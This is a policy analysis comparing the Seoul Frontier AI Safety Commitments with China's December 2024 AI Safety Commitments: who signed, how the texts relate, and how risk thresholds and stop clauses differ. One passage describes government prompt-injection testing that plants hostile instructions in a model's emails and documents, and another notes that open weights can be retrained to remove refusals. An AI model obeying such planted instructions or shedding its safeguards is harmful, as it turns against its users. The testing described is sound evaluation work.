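# What Chinese AI Companies Promised: The Seoul Commitments and the December 2024 AI Safety Commitments

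## The two pledges, who signed them and the terms they use

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, better known as the Seoul Commitments, and the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) are two sets of voluntary promises that AI developers made in 2024. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Seoul Commitments together with sixteen companies from around the world at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry consortium, published the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024 with seventeen Chinese companies as signatories. At the end of that year, Zhipu AI of Beijing was the only company that had signed both.

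Both documents cover how a developer looks for dangers in its models, tests the models, protects them from attack and informs outsiders, and they share some wording.

### The Seoul Commitments

The AI Seoul Summit was the second in a series of international meetings that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a UK government press release from the opening day, lists the sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from North America; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu from China.

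The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) opens with a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and a paragraph of current best practices that the companies affirm. Eight numbered commitments follow under three "outcomes": companies manage the risks of their models (I to V), they are accountable for doing so (VI), and they are open about it with outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII). The text ends with a few definitions. Its first paragraph uses the word "voluntary", and a company that does nothing faces no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner whom the UK government quoted among the supporters, welcomed the pledge but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

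The organisers approached other Chinese companies besides Zhipu before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Singer suggests that the others may have stayed away for reasons other than lack of interest. The approach shows only that they had the chance to sign.

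Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019, and the company, now called Z.ai, has released its GLM series of large language models since March 2021. On 8 January 2026 it listed its shares in Hong Kong, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Its market value rose from about $7 billion then to about $65 billion by mid-July, and its revenue in 2025 was $105 million. These figures come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, to be probably the most capable model anyone could download at the time, and roughly level with an OpenAI model released six months earlier. Zhipu was a smaller firm when it signed in Seoul, with Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi among its backers. At the start of 2025, Singer ranked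 it third by market share among Chinese suppliers of language models to businesses. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke at the signing of the need "to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards".

### The December 2024 Commitments

Seventeen Chinese firms endorsed the AIIA's text on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. An English copy of the text (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, is dated 1 December, which may be a placeholder if the archivists knew only the month. 24 December is more likely, since Concordia AI follows these events closely and names a specific day.

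In the preamble to the December text, the companies present their promises as "industry self-regulation" and accept the oversight of "all stakeholders". Six commitments follow, each a headline with a few sentences of detail. They cover safety teams and risk management, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. The list of signatories comes last. The text defines no terms and sets no deadline, and Concordia AI points out that the pledge has no binding enforcement.

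Accounts differ on who issued it. Concordia AI credits the AIIA, while Singer has the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) announcing the pledge and the AIIA leading the effort. The difference matters little, because the two bodies are closely tied. The AIIA dates from 2017 and counts the best-known Chinese technology firms and universities among its members, as New America's *Translation* (2019) noted when the alliance drafted an earlier "joint pledge" on self-discipline. CAICT is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and it runs the AIIA's secretariat. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, according to the notice with which CAICT published CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a revised version of the pledge. (CnAISDA, the China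 AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of Chinese research institutions and CAICT is a member.)

"Voluntary" means something slightly different in each pledge. The ministry guides the AIIA, and Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the December promises particular weight with Chinese companies. His argument has a precedent, since AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later became a foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an AIIA text can reasonably suspect that some of it will become law. The governments behind the Seoul text have no comparable power over Chinese companies.

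### Who is on which list

The December list consists of registered company names, several of which hide a familiar firm.

| Company | Name on the December 2024 list | Known for | On the Seoul list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | GLM models | Yes, from 21 May 2024 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai Xiyu Technology | Multimodal models, character chatbots | Yes, by 7 February 2025 |
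| 01.AI | Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | Open language models | Yes, by 7 February 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research | Open language models | No |
| Alibaba | Alibaba (China) | Online retail, cloud, Qwen models | No |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems | WeChat, games, Hunyuan models | No |
| Baidu | Beijing Baidu Network Technology | Web search, Ernie models | No |
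| ByteDance (cloud arm) | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | Cloud services of TikTok's parent | No |
| Huawei | Huawei Technologies | Telecoms equipment, chips | No |
| Ant Group | Ant Technology Group | Alipay payments | No |
| iFlytek | iFlytek | Speech recognition | No |
| SenseTime | Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology | Computer vision | No |
| Megvii | Beijing Megvii Technology | Face recognition | No |
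| Fourth Paradigm | Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology | AI software for businesses | No |
| 360 | 360 Security Technology | Antivirus software | No |
| China Telecom (AI arm) | China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology | State telecoms operator | No |
| China Mobile | China Mobile Communications Group | State telecoms operator | No |

MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments after the Chinese ones. The UK government has revised its web page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) once, on 7 February 2025, to add companies to the original list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them that day as MiniMax, 01.AI, the American chipmaker Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic. These additions brought the number of signatories to twenty, three days before the Paris summit.

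Three Chinese firms signed both pledges: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. None of them is among China's large technology groups. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei signed only the AIIA's December text, as did ByteDance, through a cloud subsidiary rather than the parent company. Where the Seoul text goes further than the December text, the extra promises apply to only those three Chinese developers.

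Some well-known developers, including Moonshot, Baichuan and ModelBest, signed neither pledge. The clearest case is Moonshot, an Alibaba-backed start-up that, by Singer's account, released a reasoning model around the turn of 2025 to compete with OpenAI's o1. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes a June 2024 conference in Beijing where the heads of four leading start-ups gave their views on AI safety. Baichuan's chief executive likened artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Moonshot's raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own, and ModelBest's spoke about the risks of models in robots and consumer devices. Zhipu's chief executive pointed to his company's signature in Seoul, and Zhipu is the only one of the four companies that signed either pledge.

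By the end of July 2025, the website that CAICT and the AIIA had set up for the Chinese pledge listed five more signatories, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and they brought the total to 22. None of the five is a leading developer of large models, and Moonshot had still not signed.

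Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek stayed. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a "second round" of commitments in July 2025. A reader replied under the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, which no company had signed yet, and that DeepSeek had just reported on how it carried out the original promises. Concordia AI's account fits the reader's version better, since it describes the five newcomers as joining the original seventeen companies, including DeepSeek.

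### The terms

**Frontier AI** is the subject of the whole Seoul text. The UK and Republic of Korea governments define it as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A chatbot model that writes code, explains a contract and plans an experiment as well as its best rivals qualifies, but a chess program that beats every human does not, because it does only one thing. The threshold rises as the leading models improve. "The most advanced models" is better read as a class than as the one or two best, since IBM and Samsung signed too and neither led the field in 2024. On a stricter reading, no Seoul promise would apply to Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which CAISI found lagged behind the American frontier. The December promises instead concern AI models in general, with some extra attention to large ones.

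**Red-teaming** is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. If it is done before release, the developer can still fix the faults it finds. When CAISI examined GLM-5.2, its testers had the model work as an office assistant, planted hostile instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it had to read, and counted how often it followed them. Publicly known attacks never succeeded. The testers also ran a program that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist those for longer than the other downloadable models in the test but not as long as the closed American ones.

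A **safety framework** is a document in which a company explains how it identifies severe risks, at what point a risk becomes intolerable, and what it will do when a model reaches that point. For example, a company might say it will withhold any model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon until it has effective safeguards. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

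**Open weights** are the numbers a model has learned in training, published so that anyone can download them, run the model and retrain it. For its tests, CAISI downloaded Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own machines. Someone with worse intentions can do the same and then make the model stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot recall a published model, so promises about what happens before release matter more for companies that publish their weights, as Zhipu and DeepSeek do.

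The last term, the Chinese word **anquan** (安全), covers both safety, meaning that a system does no accidental harm, and security, meaning protection against an attacker. If a delivery robot hits a pedestrian because it misjudged the distance, that is an anquan problem, and so is a thief taking over the robot by radio. Translators have to choose between the two English words, and even official translators have been inconsistent. Concordia AI notes that the official English version of a major Communist Party decision of July 2024 used AI "safety" where translations of some earlier documents used "security".

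The difficulty appears in the first line of the AIIA's pledge. In the 2024 English copy, the companies promise to set up "safety teams", while the 2025 English text says "security and safety teams". According to Concordia AI, the first five commitments did not change between the versions, so the difference comes from the translation. When the companies promise anquan testing of their models, the word could mean testing for dangerous behaviour, for weaknesses that a hacker could use, or for both, and only the surrounding details can show which.

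## How much of the December 2024 text comes from Seoul

In January 2025 Singer wrote that there were "good reasons to believe" that Seoul had "directly inspired" the December 2024 Commitments. The two texts only partly support this claim. Most of what they share goes back to promises that American companies made to the White House in 2023. The Seoul text added rules on intolerable risk, which barely appear in the Chinese text.

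### Singer's argument

His main evidence is the wording, which he calls similar and sometimes identical. In his reading, both texts commit companies to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open with governments and the public about what frontier models can and cannot do, and to build organisations that keep those models secure. Both also call for basic research into the risks of large models and for using frontier models on global problems.

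He adds that some Chinese companies probably knew what the Seoul pledge would contain, since its organisers had approached them beforehand. He also argues that China often launches a domestic project in "Party-speak" before it joins an international one, because a policy idea lasts longer there if people can trace it to Chinese roots. His example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first summit's statement on AI risks.

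The example fits only loosely. In 2023 the Chinese document came out before the international one, but the Seoul text had been public for seven months when the AIIA published its pledge. The habit Singer describes can explain why China would want its own version, but not where the wording came from. After MiniMax and 01.AI, no other Chinese company had joined the international pledge by September 2025, when it still had twenty signatories, according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

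Singer concedes that the texts differ in substance. The Chinese text has fuller requirements on data and infrastructure. It also has a line on open-source releases, an area in which companies such as DeepSeek compete well abroad. The Seoul text centres on "redlines", his word for levels of risk that a company should not cross.

Singer's summary also makes the texts look more alike than they are, because it describes three of the Chinese promises in Seoul's vocabulary. The Chinese companies promise red-teaming, but their text never mentions severe threats. They promise openness to "all stakeholders" without naming governments, and they promise to use AI on society's problems without singling out frontier models.

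### The two texts side by side

The table compares the six commitments in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) with the closest passages in the Seoul text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments. "Best practices" refers to the paragraph before Seoul's numbered commitments.

| December 2024 commitment | Nearest Seoul passage | Shared words in English | Only in the Chinese text |
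|---|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams and risk management | Numbered commitments I, III, IV and VI: risk assessment, mitigation, procedures, internal roles | "life cycle", "processes", "mitigation" | Risk baselines instead of thresholds; safety measures for open-source releases |
| II. Testing before release | Best practices: "internal and external red-teaming" | "red-teaming" | Tests of reasoning and of performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law |
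| III. Training and operational data | No counterpart | None | Defences against data poisoning (planted bad training data); encryption; user privacy |
| IV. Infrastructure | Best practices: cybersecurity, reporting of vulnerabilities | "vulnerabilities" | Penetration tests (staged break-ins); emergency response |
| V. Transparency | Best practices: public reports on capabilities, limitations and uses; numbered commitment VII | "capabilities", "limitations", "transparency" | Warnings about risks in service agreements |
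| VI. Research | Best practices: research on societal risks, AI for the "greatest challenges" | "research", "challenges" | Bias and discrimination; AI agents and robots |

Seoul's best-practices paragraph lists eight practices, and four of them recur in the Chinese text: red-teaming, public reports on what a model can do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on great challenges. Commitment IV partly matches two more. In it, the Chinese companies promise to protect their infrastructure, rather than model weights specifically, and to look for weaknesses themselves, rather than encourage outsiders to find them. The closest match to Seoul's "information sharing" is a promise to publish research findings. The Chinese text contains no promise to mark AI-generated images and sound.

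Only Commitment I resembles Seoul's numbered commitments. Both cover the whole life of a model, assign responsibility for safety within the company and call for set procedures to deal with risks. But Seoul's signatories also promise to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable and, in the extreme, not to build a model at all. The Chinese signatories promise "realistic safety risk baselines", but their text specifies no consequence for crossing one.

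Concordia AI also compared the Chinese pledge with international efforts and wrote that Commitment VI, on frontier research, aligns with international priorities. It made no claim about where the text came from.

The December English text is a translation, so words it shares with the Seoul text may not match the Chinese. The Chinese wording is available in CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a revised pledge whose first five commitments are nearly word for word those of December. There, the "vulnerabilities" that companies report in their infrastructure are 安全隐患, roughly "safety hazards", and a model's "capabilities" are 功能, "functions". The translation can also hide similarities. In English the companies "provide clear information" about their models, but in Chinese they "publicly disclose" it (公开披露), which is closer to Seoul's "publicly report". This passage is the closest match between the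 two pledges in either language, since both pledges list what a model can do, where to use it and where it falls short.

### The White House promises of 2023

The best-practices paragraph in the Seoul Commitments borrows the eight headings of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in the same order and in nearly the same words. The heading on "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" is unchanged.

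President Biden announced these promises on 21 July 2023. The law firm WilmerHale's blog post *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the first seven companies to make them. All seven later signed in Seoul, as did Cohere and IBM, which were among eight more companies the White House announced in September. Nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had therefore already made the American promises. The White House had also consulted twenty governments, including the two behind the Seoul text.

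The Seoul Commitments mostly shorten what they take from the American companies' earlier promises. The companies had promised red-teaming for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, with biological and cyber risks as examples. The Seoul text replaces this list with "severe and novel threats". The companies had also promised research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy", which the Seoul text reduces to the general phrase "societal risks".

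The Chinese text is closer to the American one than to Seoul's in two places. Commitment VI names bias and discrimination among the risks to study, which Seoul's text leaves out but the White House text includes. It also refers to challenges "faced by society", which is closer to the American phrase "society's greatest challenges" than to Seoul's "the world's greatest challenges". Both similarities could be coincidental. "Society" is an ordinary word, and the AIIA had a domestic reason to mention discrimination because, as Concordia AI reports, Chinese developers already had to test public chatbots for it before registering them. Still, all four shared practices were in the American text ten months before the Seoul summit, so the AIIA could have found them there.

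### The Chinese sources

The idea of Chinese companies promising good conduct through the AIIA is five years older than the Seoul text. The alliance released a draft "joint pledge" (公约) on self-discipline on 31 May 2019 and invited comments from members and the public until 30 June. The draft's stated aims, in New America's translation, included clarifying basic principles and "operational guides" for developing and using AI. New America found the contents fairly general, though they included the phrase "secure/safe and controllable" (安全可控).

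Singer counts the 2019 pledge among the AIIA work behind China's later regulations on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what an app shows its users. He names no clause that passed from the pledge into a regulation, so readers have only his word for the link. It is plausible, because CAICT officials led the AIIA working groups involved. The regulations have real effects. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (AI risk governance report, 2024) says developers had registered nearly 2,500 algorithms for "deep synthesis", the official term for the technology behind deepfakes, by November 2024. The White House also presented its own voluntary commitments as a stage before regulation, calling them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

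More recent Chinese work comes closer to the content of the December text. In December 2023 CAICT and the AIIA published an "AI risk management system", and in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, they launched a safety benchmark for large models with more than 500,000 test inputs. CAICT describes both in the 2024 report and argues there that industry can respond to new risks faster than legislators.

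Much of that report's advice to companies also appears in Commitments I to IV. CAICT recommends a dedicated risk team under a responsible leader, risk management throughout a system's life, red-teaming, checks for poisoned training data, and emergency plans for damaged or attacked hardware. The report and the pledge came out in the same month, so either could be based on the other. But the promises on data and infrastructure have little or no precedent in the Seoul text and most likely came from CAICT's own work.

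### What CAICT knew and what it left out

CAICT has published little about how it wrote the pledge. In its 2026 report, it says it researched, drafted and published the text through the AIIA. In the same paragraph, it mentions the Seoul Commitments as a parallel case and credits them to Britain's AI Safety Institute, but it does not link the origins of the two texts.

CAICT certainly knew about the Seoul pledge when the AIIA published its own. CAICT's December 2024 report notes that sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to set "risk thresholds" (风险阈值) and to pause development and deployment if the risk became too great. The report calls the Seoul pledge 前沿人工智能安全承诺, "Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Without the word "frontier", this is exactly the Chinese title of the AIIA's pledge. Singer does not mention this match, though it supports his case more than most of the shared phrases do. The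 AIIA had called its 2019 text a "joint pledge", and the new title follows the Seoul one. But the title also simply describes the contents, so the match suggests borrowing without proving it.

Similar wording can show that two texts are related, but not whether one drew on the other or both drew on an earlier source. Distinctive features that appear in both texts but not in earlier sources would be better evidence of borrowing. Apart from the title, the December text shares hardly any such features with Seoul. The four shared practices are all in the White House text. The language of identifying, assessing and mitigating risks is standard in the field, and CAICT cites American and international risk management documents that were available before Seoul. The December text also omits the most distinctive parts of the Seoul text: the thresholds, the safety framework with a deadline, and the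 role of home governments in setting limits.

The Seoul commitments may have influenced the December text even where the wording differs. A drafter could well have softened Seoul's thresholds into a "risk baseline" that each company sets for itself. Only early drafts or the people involved could confirm that. On the present evidence, Seoul probably prompted the AIIA to write a new pledge and perhaps supplied its title, but most of the promises probably came from the older American text and CAICT's own work.

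The omission of thresholds looks deliberate, since CAICT had described them accurately in the same month. Singer suggests that redlines could have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. But CAICT itself advised companies, in its 2024 report, to postpone or cancel deploying a system if it poses a high-priority risk that they cannot soon reduce. CAICT may have doubted that seventeen companies would sign a promise to do so.

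## Risk limits and the promise not to build or deploy

Six of the eight numbered Seoul commitments deal with limits on risk. Together they commit a company to assess how dangerous a model is, decide how much danger it will accept, reduce the danger to that level if it can, and not build or deploy the model if it can't. Commitment I of the December 2024 text covers only some of these steps, in a headline and three sentences. In it, companies promise to set a kind of limit, but they don't promise to stop building or deploying a model that reaches it.

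### The Seoul procedure

The procedure that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published starts with a risk assessment. Under commitment I, companies assess a frontier model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They look at what the model can do, where they will deploy it, and how well the existing safeguards hold up under foreseeable use and misuse. Including misuse makes the assessment harder to pass, because the safeguards must also hold up against users who try to get round them. Companies should also consider results from outside testers, again "as appropriate".

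Commitment II introduces the threshold, the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A company can base it on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or several of these. An outsider or the company itself should be able to tell whether a model has breached the threshold, so "we will not release a dangerous model" would not be enough. The company should explain how it arrived at the threshold and give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. It also monitors how close its models are to breaching the threshold.

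METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the thresholds companies had published by December 2025. One of Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had a similar threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and measured the model's help to a novice against the tools available in 2021. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds like these only stand in for risk, because they do not express how likely a harm is or how severe it would be.

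Under commitment III, companies explain how they will choose mitigations and put them in place. The two examples given are changing how the system behaves, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests, and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

Commitment IV covers models whose risk meets or exceeds the threshold. Companies set out in advance what they will do in that case, and they continue to develop or deploy the model only if they judge that the risk left after mitigation would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can bring the risk under the threshold, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

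Breaching a limit does not by itself end a project, because the company may first try to reduce the risk. In the UK government press release, Bengio described the promise as one to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe". That fits the wording, which bans building or deploying a model only while no mitigation works.

The text is less clear about what a company should compare with the threshold. In commitment II, the threshold seems to be a trigger, so a model that reaches it needs adequate mitigation. In commitment IV, it is a limit that the risk must stay under after mitigation. A threshold defined only by capability works well as a trigger but poorly as a limit, because teaching a model to refuse questions changes what users get out of it more than what it is able to do. To apply the stop clause literally, a company needs a threshold for the risk that remains with the safeguards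 on.

The clause covers development as well as release, which makes sense because thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model and the company's own staff may already be using it. But the commitments require testing during training only "as appropriate". A company that tests only just before release will discover an intolerable risk too late to keep its promise not to develop the model.

Under Commitment V, companies promise to keep investing in better ways to assess risk, define thresholds and check mitigations, and to take account of new international standards and research. Under Commitment VI, they promise to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" for all of this, and to keep their internal governance under review. Neither commitment requires a particular post, such as a head of safety.

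### Who sets the threshold

Each company sets its own risk limits. It should do so with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", its home government, defined as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Zhipu this means China. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge but have no particular say in Zhipu's limits. The Chinese government has a formal role even though it did not announce the pledge, but the role is weak because a company can skip consultation it considers inappropriate.

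One official Chinese source for such input is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It has an appendix on how to grade AI risks. Zhipu could base a threshold on that appendix, though the Seoul text does not require it to.

Thresholds should also align with international agreements that the home government has joined. This requirement is less strict than it sounds. China, for example, is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention doesn't specify how much help a language model may give a would-be attacker. Governments had not agreed on thresholds either when the companies signed. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 nations agreed the next day, at the end of the Seoul summit, to develop shared thresholds, including for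 help with biological and chemical weapons.

Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, welcomed the pledge but said that thresholds "need to be interoperable", so that they protect people beyond the company that sets them. As things stand, one company could judge a model's risks intolerable and another could release a model just like it without either breaking the pledge.

### How much freedom the wording leaves

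The Seoul text does not define "severe", "adequately" or "as appropriate", though its commitments depend heavily on all three. A company can leave a harm out of the procedure by deciding that it is not "severe". "Adequately" is close to circular, because a mitigation is adequate if it makes the risk tolerable, and the company decides what is tolerable. "As appropriate" occurs three times in commitments I and II, where it weakens the promises on testing during training, outside evaluations and government input.

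Companies can also move the threshold. The text's opening paragraph allows their approaches to "evolve" with the science, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. A company whose next model is about to breach a threshold could raise it, explain why in a blog post and go ahead with the model. Because the pledge is voluntary, the main restraint is probably the awkward questions the company would face.

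Companies have used this freedom differently in their published frameworks. Of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The stop clause covers both deployment and development, but only six companies had conditions for both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI, for instance, had conditions for deployment only. None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks also differ in how often companies test, how much of a buffer they leave below a threshold, and whether the most drastic step is to pause development or to delete the model's weights.

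This freedom is defensible because in 2024 nobody knew how to measure most of these risks well, and a fixed number in the text might have been wrong within a year. But the flexible wording covers the steps that determine whether the stop clause applies. Although the clause is firm, a company can avoid triggering it by setting a high enough threshold.

### The December 2024 version: a leader, a team and a baseline

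In Commitment I of the China AI Industry Alliance text, each company promises to designate a leader responsible for AI safety and security and to set up specialist teams to assess risks and govern safety within the company. This is more concrete than Seoul's commitment VI. An outsider can ask a Chinese signatory to name its responsible leader, whereas Seoul's "roles" and "responsibilities" could be spread across a dozen departments. The Chinese promise also has no "as appropriate" qualifier, but it doesn't mention sufficient resources, so a team of two would satisfy it.

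Companies then promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", to take appropriate safety measures when they release models openly, and to manage risk throughout development and deployment. Finally, they outline processes and measures for identifying and mitigating risks.

In the Chinese wording, which CnAISDA printed in the 2025 version, companies set 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, literally "safety risk baselines that fit actual needs". "Realistic" is a reasonable but loose translation. The text does not specify whose needs count, but they are most likely the company's own, since it sets the baseline on its own initiative (主动). The company does not have to consult anyone, explain its choice or give examples.

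The choice between 阈值 and 基线 also matters. CAICT's term for the Seoul threshold is 风险阈值, in which 阈值 is the ordinary scientific word for a point at which something changes. 基线, "baseline", is looser. In computer security it usually means a minimum standard, such as a list of settings that every server must have. A threshold in the Seoul sense marks the point where a risk is too high. If a baseline is only the least that a company does for safety, a model could meet it and still pose a severe risk that it doesn't cover.

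Neither language version specifies a consequence for missing the baseline. The closest provision is the promise about processes and measures, which uses the Chinese verb 应对, meaning "respond to" or "deal with". A company could meet it with a process that bars the release of any model that misses the baseline, or with one that only requires a warning in the user manual.

The December text has no penalty clause, but it can fairly be read as intending that products must meet the minimum standard, since the term implies it. However, a company that fails its own standard can lower it, and the text doesn't require the company to tell anyone. Seoul's signatories at least have to publish their reasons.

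### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to know whether its new model helps untrained people with a hazardous laboratory task. It recruits 200 novices. Half may use only a search engine, and 10% of that group succeed. The other half may also use the model, and 36% of them succeed. The model has raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, which exceeds the company's limit of 20.

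The company then trains the model to refuse such requests and repeats the test. In one case, 18% of the novices with the model succeed, 8 points more than without it. In the other, 32% succeed, 22 points more than without it. In the table, the company is assumed to have called its limit a threshold under the Seoul text and a baseline under the Chinese one.

| Result | Seoul Commitments | December 2024 Commitments |
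|---|---|---|
| Rise of 26 points before mitigation | Follow the process set out for a breach; continue only if mitigation will bring the rise below 20 | Follow the company's own process for dealing with risks |
| Rise of 8 points after mitigation | Development and deployment may go ahead; monitoring continues | Release may go ahead |
| Rise of 22 points, other mitigations still untried | No deployment, and further development only if the company judges that mitigation will bring the rise below 20 | No bar to release |
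| Rise of 22 points, and nothing else works | No development or deployment at all | No bar to release |

In the last two rows, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI would have to hold the model back because they signed both pledges. DeepSeek or Alibaba could release it without breaking the December commitments, as long as they had tested it and followed their own procedures. Chinese law or their own rules might still stop them.

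The Seoul text is less mechanical than the table makes it look, because it has no rule for handling margins of error. With 100 people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error on a rise of 22 points is about 11 points either way, so the true rise could be anywhere from 11 to 33. For the rise of 8, the range is from just below zero to about 18. A cautious company would compare the top of the range with the threshold, while a less cautious one would use the middle. If the measured rise were 15, the cautious company would stop and the other would go ahead.

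The comparison group matters even more. Suppose the first hundred novices had been allowed an older model that anyone can download, and 24% of them had succeeded. The new model's 36% would then be a rise of only 12 points, and the company could release it without any mitigation. Risk managers call this difference the marginal risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises developers for measuring it from inconsistent starting points. (The English literature also calls the starting point a "baseline", but this is unrelated to the Chinese promise.) The argument for using a rival's model is that a release adds little danger if the same danger is already freely available. But this method allows each new model to be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass.

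If a company publishes its model's weights, the good result may not last. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), of Concordia AI and Zhipu, note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. They recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through retraining. In the example, retraining could take the rise from 8 points back towards 26. Since Seoul's commitment I asks for mitigations that work against foreseeable misuse, and retraining is easy to foresee, Zhipu should use the higher figure before it publishes the weights. On this reading, the stop clause is much stricter for Zhipu than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

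### Why the December text has no stop clause

Singer suggests the reason is that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost growth, but he cites no drafter or official.

Later documents fit his account. The opening principles of TC260's 2026 framework call AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), although the same sentence gives development and safety equal weight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), analyzing the framework's previous version, described China as trying to advance frontier safety "without the need for heavy-handed regulatory interventions". The preamble to the December pledge itself promises high-level safety in support of "high-quality development".

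But the countries behind the Seoul text wanted growth too. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the Seoul pledge as a way to unlock AI's "transformative potential for economic growth". And if Beijing had found promises not to build or deploy models intolerable, it could have discouraged Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from signing the Seoul text.

The other explanation is that a promise from Alibaba to stop would add nothing to the Chinese government's existing power to stop it. Governments ask companies for voluntary promises when they lack the law or the authority to give orders, as the British and South Korean governments largely did in Seoul. The Chinese government can refuse to let a service open or order a company to take it down. It already required developers to test and register public chatbots before the December pledge.

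Recent policy gives the argument some support. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which includes Reuters material, describes a system that relies on developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Rules from May 2026 require developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. A mandatory national standard for agents was still in draft in September 2026.

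But licensing replaces only part of the stop clause. Chatbot registration applies to services that are about to reach the public, while the clause also bars a company from developing a model whose risks it cannot control. A regulator may not hear of such a model while it is in training or only employees use it. The state also can't use its powers until it learns that a model is dangerous, and the developer usually finds out first. With a promised threshold, the authorities would have known what result to ask about.

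The two explanations are compatible, and the second seems more useful. Strong state powers explain why officials could leave out a stop clause without feeling they had given up control, though it is unknown whether the drafters reasoned this way. Those powers do not show that the clause would have been redundant.

### A Chinese framework with red lines

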